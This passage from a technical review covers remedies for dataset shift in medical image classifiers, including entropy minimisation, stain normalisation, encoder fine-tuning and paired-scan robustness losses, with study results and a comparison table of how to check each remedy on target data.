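For two classes, a prediction of 60% has an entropy of 0.67 and one of 90% has an entropy of 0.33. Lowering the average entropy pushes the boundary between the classes away from dense groups of patients. This helps if each group contains a single class and most patients are already on the correct side of the boundary. The method assumes that the shift has made the model's predictions less confident without reversing them.

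Entropy is also close to zero for a network that confidently classifies every patient as healthy. A long run of healthy patients pushes the network towards doing this, and because each update starts from the last, errors can build up and mistakes become more confident. A team can limit the damage by resetting the network regularly and watching the share of patients it flags, though a change in that share might also reflect a real change in disease. Before using either version, the team should replay labelled target patients in their real order and batch sizes, because these failures would not show up in the evenly mixed batches of a shuffled test set.

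### Stain normalisation

In pathology, harmonisation usually starts with colour. Laboratories stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns nuclei purple-blue, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. Stain normalisation recolours each slide to resemble a reference slide.

The Macenko method converts each pixel's brightness I to optical density, −log(I/I₀), where I₀ is the brightness without tissue. Optical density is proportional to the amount of dye. The method then finds the colour directions of the slide's two dyes, calculates how much of each dye every pixel contains, and redraws the pixel with the reference slide's dye colours. The Vahadane method also separates the dyes, using a technique meant to preserve the tissue's structure. The Reinhard method matches the mean and spread of each colour channel to the reference without separating the dyes.

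Colour normalisation needs no diagnostic labels, and a new laboratory can apply it to one slide at a time. It can also remove information about disease. Tumours often look darker and more purple because their nuclei are densely packed. If a team matches the average colour of every small patch, a patch full of tumour will lose some of that darkness. Estimating the correction from a whole slide or a whole laboratory is safer, provided the slides or laboratories being matched have a similar mix of tissue.

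Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, show that a method can handle simulated colour differences between laboratories and still fail on patients from other institutions. They recoloured one public collection to imitate five laboratories and compared ten training algorithms on simulated laboratories left out of training. Their own algorithm, which trains the network to give the same answer for two colourings of the same image, had the highest AUC, 0.906, though its lead over the strongest rivals was not statistically decisive. On 150 patients from other institutions, every method did no better than chance.

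Hua and Zhou attribute the failure to magnification, since the new images showed tissue at a different scale. The imitation laboratories differed only in colour, so the benchmark could not have revealed a problem with scale. They also found 28 identical image files that the public collection listed under both cancer and normal tissue, and repeated the benchmark without them.

Colour is also only one of the image features that differ between hospitals. In the lymph-node experiments by Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, classifiers still relied on other such features after colour normalisation.

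### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

A more thorough approach changes the encoder, the foundation model that turns patches into features. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Alexandre Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders without diagnostic labels. The average PathoROB robustness index, which is higher when features reflect tissue more than hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. These are seven of the ten, with their average scores on 63 slide-level tasks from a separate benchmark, Patho-Bench:

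| Encoder | Index before | Index after | Patho-Bench before | Patho-Bench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 | 0.87 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 55.4 | 56.8 |

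The index rose for all ten encoders. On patches from five Dutch hospitals not used in fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features grouped mainly by hospital before fine-tuning and by tumour and normal tissue afterwards. Phikon improved much less on those patches, from 0.01 to 0.24, so fine-tuning doesn't fix the problem for every encoder.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning did no overall harm, but performance on other tasks improved less than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 43% improvement in performance, which matches the average fall in each encoder's summed rank across three benchmarks, where lower is better. The underlying scores rose by 1.7 points on Patho-Bench and from 0.398 to 0.411 on a test of predicting gene activity. H0-mini did slightly worse on THUNDER, a benchmark of patch-level tasks. UNI2-h's rank there improved, with gains mainly in calibration and resistance to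 deliberately altered images, but its score with a simple linear classifier fell from 86.3 to 85.5.

Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure whether a classifier for a particular task will work at another hospital. They tested features and task scores, but did not train a diagnostic model at one hospital and compare its losses at other hospitals before and after fine-tuning.

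From their analysis of why fine-tuning works, they conclude that correlation alignment and similar corrections to finished features can remove only part of the shift. Fine-tuning improved how well one encoder matched the same tissue across scanners, and it did so throughout much of the network, not only in the last layer. In that encoder's features, changing the scanner did appear to move all the patches by roughly the same amount, which on its own would suggest that subtracting a constant is enough.

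An alternative that needs less compute is to train a small add-on and keep the encoder's own parameters fixed. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, did this with strongly altered training images. The resulting features had fewer signs of the data set they came from, but the researchers claim only that they "may" be more robust.

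### Robustness losses in the diagnostic model

In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) leave the encoder unchanged and change how the diagnostic model learns from its features. They scanned nearly all their training slides on two scanners and aligned the two scans so that each patch in one had a matching patch of the same tissue in the other. They then added two terms to the usual loss. One pulls the features of matching patches together and pushes those of patches from different patients apart. The other is the squared difference between the model's scores for the two scans, so scores of 0.7 and 0.4 for the same slide add 0.09 before weighting.

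The main weakness of adversarial and correlation alignment is that they can make sick patients resemble healthy ones when disease rates differ between scanners. Pairing avoids this because both scans in a pair show the same tissue and have the same diagnosis, so each class is equally common on both scanners.

The study used 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients and eight encoders. The main test for predicting bowel cancer survival compared up to six images per patient: five scans of one slide made in Norway, and one of another slide from the same tumour prepared in Britain. With ordinary training, two images of the same patient received the same classification 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the encoder. With the extra losses, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight encoders. Three of the five Norwegian scanners were new to the model, so the improvement extended beyond the pair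 it had trained on.

Agreement alone proves little, since a model that gives every patient the same score has perfect agreement. But the model's ranking of patients by survival also improved significantly for every encoder except Virchow2. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement from 80% to 97%. Giving the extra losses too much weight raised agreement further but reduced accuracy. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 across encoders and tasks, so a team needs a suitable development set to choose it.

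The loss on the scores produced most of the gain in agreement. The loss on the features alone gave modest and uneven gains, and Henriksen and colleagues suggest that later layers can amplify the remaining scanner differences. This is a reason to be cautious about features with a high robustness index, although Filiot and colleagues changed the encoder much more deeply than a loss on its finished features could. Neither group tested the other's method, and a team could use both.

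Scanning every training slide twice is expensive, but the finished model needs only one scan per patient. One group of Japanese patients had only single scans, so Henriksen and colleagues made the second image by heavily distorting the first. They expect artificial pairs to help in general, though probably less than real ones. The method has so far been tried on two tasks in one type of cancer. Pairs of scans also contain no information about a new hospital's patients or labelling rules.

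### Checking a remedy on the target

Whatever the method, the team should test the original and modified models on the same labelled target patients, excluding any it used for tuning. It should compare their accuracy and check which patients only the modified model gets wrong, because a method that forces disease rates to match will make most of its new mistakes in one class.

| Remedy | Data it needs | Shift it can repair | Shift it leaves | Check on labelled target data |
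| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on target examples | Labelled target data | Any shift the examples cover | Later changes, other sites | Test on target patients kept out of training |
| Importance weighting | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Covariate shift with good overlap | Concept shift, inputs absent from the source | Compare the weighted source error with the measured target error |
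| Label-shift correction | Source error rates, predictions on the target | A new disease rate | Changed appearance within a class | Compare the estimated disease rate with the rate in a random sample |
| Adversarial or correlation alignment | Labelled source, unlabelled target during training | Acquisition shift with similar class rates | Label shift, concept shift, shortcuts | Compare sensitivity and specificity with those of the unadapted model |
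| Invariant or worst-group training | Several labelled sources | Links that vary between the sources, or weak results in known groups | Changes that no source shows | Compare with equally tuned ordinary training at each new site |
| Updating normalisation statistics | Large, mixed batches of unlabelled target data | A uniform change in features | Label shift, concept shift | Replay patients in their real order and batch sizes |
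| Minimising entropy | Unlabelled target data | Mild blurring of the classes | Confident mistakes, concept shift | Track errors in each class over a long replay |
| Stain normalisation | A reference slide | Dye colour | Magnification, focus, patients, labels | Score the same slides with and without it, separately for tumour-rich ones |
| Fine-tuning the encoder | Images that vary in scanner and stain | Scanner and stain traces in the features | Patients, disease rate, labels | Train the same classifier on old and new features and test both at the new site |
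| Robustness losses on paired scans | Labelled training slides scanned twice | Scanner differences, some laboratory differences | Patients, disease rate, labels | Rescan labelled slides and measure both agreement and accuracy |
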